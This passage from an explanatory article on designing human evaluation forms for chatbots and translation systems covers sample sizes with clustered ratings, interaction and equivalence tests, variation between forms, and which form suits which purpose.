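Suppose the team wants to detect a shift of 0.15 points between two forms when ratings have a standard deviation of 1. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no shift, and wants an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) if there is one. If all ratings were independent, each group would need

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1^2}{0.15^2} \approx 697$$

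ratings. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

But 20 ratings from one person are not independent, because a lenient person is lenient 20 times. The usual correction, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives for trials that assign whole classes or hospital departments, is to multiply by

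$$1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and the ICC is the correlation between ratings by the same person. With 20 ratings and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each group then needs about 2,021 ratings, or roughly 101 people. All four groups together need about 400 people. If the correlation were 0.2, the factor would be 4.8 and each group would need about 167 people, so a small pilot study to estimate the correlation is worthwhile.

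Longer sessions help less than one might expect. With 40 ratings per person, each group would still need about 85 people and 3,415 ratings. Using separate groups avoids carry-over, but a two-form comparison would then need about 4,040 ratings in total. If each person used both forms, it would need only about 1,250, because each person's leniency would cancel out.

Detecting an interaction takes more ratings than detecting an overall effect because an interaction is a difference between two differences, each based on half the data. With *N* independent ratings split equally and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for the overall effect of the form and $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ for the interaction. Because the standard error is twice as large, detecting an interaction the same size as the overall effect takes four times as many ratings. Detecting one half that size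 takes 16 times as many, which is the figure in the blog post's title.

| Aim, with two forms and two chatbots | Total if ratings are independent | Total with 20 ratings per person |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.15 in all ratings | 1,394 | 4,042 |
| Interaction of 0.15, each person rates one chatbot | 5,576 | About 16,170 |
| Interaction of 0.15, each person rates ten answers from each chatbot | 5,576 | About 5,020 |

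The last row needs far fewer ratings because leniency cancels out when the same person rates both chatbots equally often. *Intra-Class Correlation Coefficient Ignorable Clustered Randomized Trials for Detecting Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) derives this result for trials that randomly assign groups. If every group has the same mix, the correlation reduces the variance instead of inflating it, multiplying it by 1 − ICC, here 0.9. With balanced sessions, detecting the interaction therefore takes only about a quarter more ratings than detecting a uniform shift. The reduction is smaller if evaluators differ a lot in which chatbot they prefer.

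The number of answers also limits what the experiment can detect. If the text box's effect varied between answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the power to detect the interaction with 100 answers from each chatbot would fall from 80% to about 59%. With 25 answers from each, power could not exceed about 42%, however many evaluators the team hired.

Interactions that reverse a ranking can be easier to find. If the text box adds 0.15 to one chatbot's score and subtracts 0.15 from the other's, the interaction is 0.30 and needs only a quarter as many ratings as an interaction of 0.15. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) makes a similar point about effects that change direction. It also cites an analysis of large replication projects in which only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects, probably in part because many of the original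 studies were too small.

A team that looks for interactions across four forms, several criteria and different types of request will probably find some by chance, so it should choose its main comparison in advance and repeat any surprising result with new answers. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* also advises researchers to decide beforehand whether their main aim is to detect an interaction, since a trial sized for the overall effects will be too small to do so.

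### Showing that two forms are close enough

A team that wants to collect justifications without affecting the ratings can use an equivalence test to check whether any difference the text box makes is small enough to ignore. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The team first sets limits, say −0.1 and 0.1 points. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect is −0.1 or lower and that it is 0.1 or higher. If it can reject both at the 5% level, the forms are equivalent for its purposes. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

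The experiment with 2,021 ratings per group is too small for this test. Its 90% interval extends about 0.088 points either side of the estimate, so the estimate would have to be within about 0.012 of zero to pass. Even if the text box had no effect, this would happen only about 18% of the time. For 80% power, each group would need about 4,970 ratings. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a spreadsheet and software for such calculations.

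The limits should depend on the decision. Suppose the team will switch to the new chatbot only if it leads by at least 0.2 points. A text box that changes the lead by less than 0.2 can shrink such a lead but can't reverse it, so the team could set limits of −0.2 and 0.2 for the interaction. With balanced sessions, the test needs about 3,080 ratings across the two groups, whereas limits of −0.1 and 0.1 would need more than 12,000. Tomek and colleagues recommend stating the limits prominently and explaining why they were chosen, so that readers with stricter standards can judge for themselves.

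### Reporting results from several forms

A confidence interval from a single form shows how much the result might change with other people or answers, but not with another reasonable form. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) call the variation that comes from the choice of task design and AI model "instrument uncertainty". They had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the experiment by Kern and colleagues using 12 task designs, and they reanalysed the human labels from the original five forms.

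Across the five forms used by human annotators, the share of labels marking a tweet as offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, and the share marking it as hate speech had one of 2.7 points. By a rough calculation, the offensive share has a margin of error of about 1.8 points from sampling 3,000 tweets, and about 6.7 points when variation between forms is included. Some of that variation comes from the annotators, since each form had different ones, and five forms give only a rough estimate of the spread.

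Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two defensible designs on the same items. Two designs can reveal a problem but can't show the full range, so studies that depend on an absolute number should try more designs. Comparing two chatbots on a single form is safer, provided β₃ is zero.

Results from testing forms on an AI judge may not carry over to people. Putting both labels on one screen lowered the share of offensive labels by 6.0 points among human annotators, but asking language models for both labels in one request raised it by 2.7 points.

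A team that has used all four forms should report the new chatbot's lead on each, for example "the new chatbot led on all four forms, by 0.05 to 0.20 points". If the lead changes sign, the team should say that the winner depends on the form. Averaging the four leads would hide this. A full report would also include:

- the exact wording, numerals and labels, where the text box was, and whether people could change their ratings
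- who the evaluators were, how the team trained and paid them, and when they did the work
- the numbers of evaluators, answers and ratings, and the drop-out on each form
- how the team assigned people to forms and ordered the answers
- the interaction with its confidence interval, and any equivalence limits set in advance

### Different forms for different purposes

Research on machine translation has compared how much work different forms take in more detail than research on chatbots has. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators use three forms. With the first, the translators marked the errors in one translation at a time. With the second, they marked the errors in two translations side by side. With the third, they only said which of two translations was better and whether it was much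 better.

The study deliberately used pairs of systems that were close in quality. All three forms still produced the same winner in each of the five Chinese-to-English pairs. For English to German, the simple choice disagreed with the other forms on one pair in five, by a margin that could be due to chance. Song and colleagues estimate that simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, but they produced the most ties.

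Translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. If two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way in both 67% of the time, compared with 24% when they saw one translation at a time. The same people used both forms, but they had marked the single translations a year earlier, so experience may explain part of the gain.

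For finding errors, the choice of people may matter more than the form. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three sets of judgments of English-to-Russian translations:

| | Original annotators, simple error form | In-house evaluators, nearly the same form | Professional translators, detailed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes per passage | 0.57 | 2.46 | 6.31 |
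| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |

The largest increase came from changing the people while keeping the form almost the same. The last step changed both, so it doesn't show how much the detailed form contributed. The additional errors people marked may also not all be real. The ranking also depended on the scoring method. On the detailed form, the human translation ranked first by average score, just ahead of the best AI system, but third by a weighted count of its errors.

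Teams can save time by dropping details they won't use. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that marking errors is quicker without sorting them into categories, and that ratings improve when annotators review errors someone has already marked.

The form used to collect training labels may affect the finished model only modestly. Kern and colleagues' models did not do better when the test labels came from the same form as the training labels. However, their hate speech model needed more data to reach acceptable performance when its training labels came from the version that put hate speech last. A team should also test its trained model with both ratings and choices, since the two gave different results for Bansal and colleagues' models.

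The table gives a reasonable starting form for each purpose, which the team can then compare with its present one:

| Purpose | Form | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking scores over time | The same rating scale every time, with a description of each point and random requests for reasons | Numerals and labels changed average ratings in surveys and on the freelance marketplace | Evaluators must re-rate some old answers each time to reveal drift, and any new form must run alongside the old one first |
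| Ranking systems | Side-by-side choices, with few or no justifications | Song and colleagues got nearly the same winners as with error marking | About a third less than error marking, but the number of pairs grows quickly and the winner may still be bad |
| Finding errors | Marked passages and a short explanation, with the same requirement for every score | Compulsory excerpts went with more accurate judgments of web pages, and Popov and colleagues found many more errors with skilled people and more time | Several minutes per passage instead of about half a minute |
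| Collecting training data | A choice, then a short justification with specific points that someone can check | Models improved when training rewarded them for matching the main points of human justifications | Writing added more than 20 seconds per text in the emotion experiment, and probably adds more for long answers |
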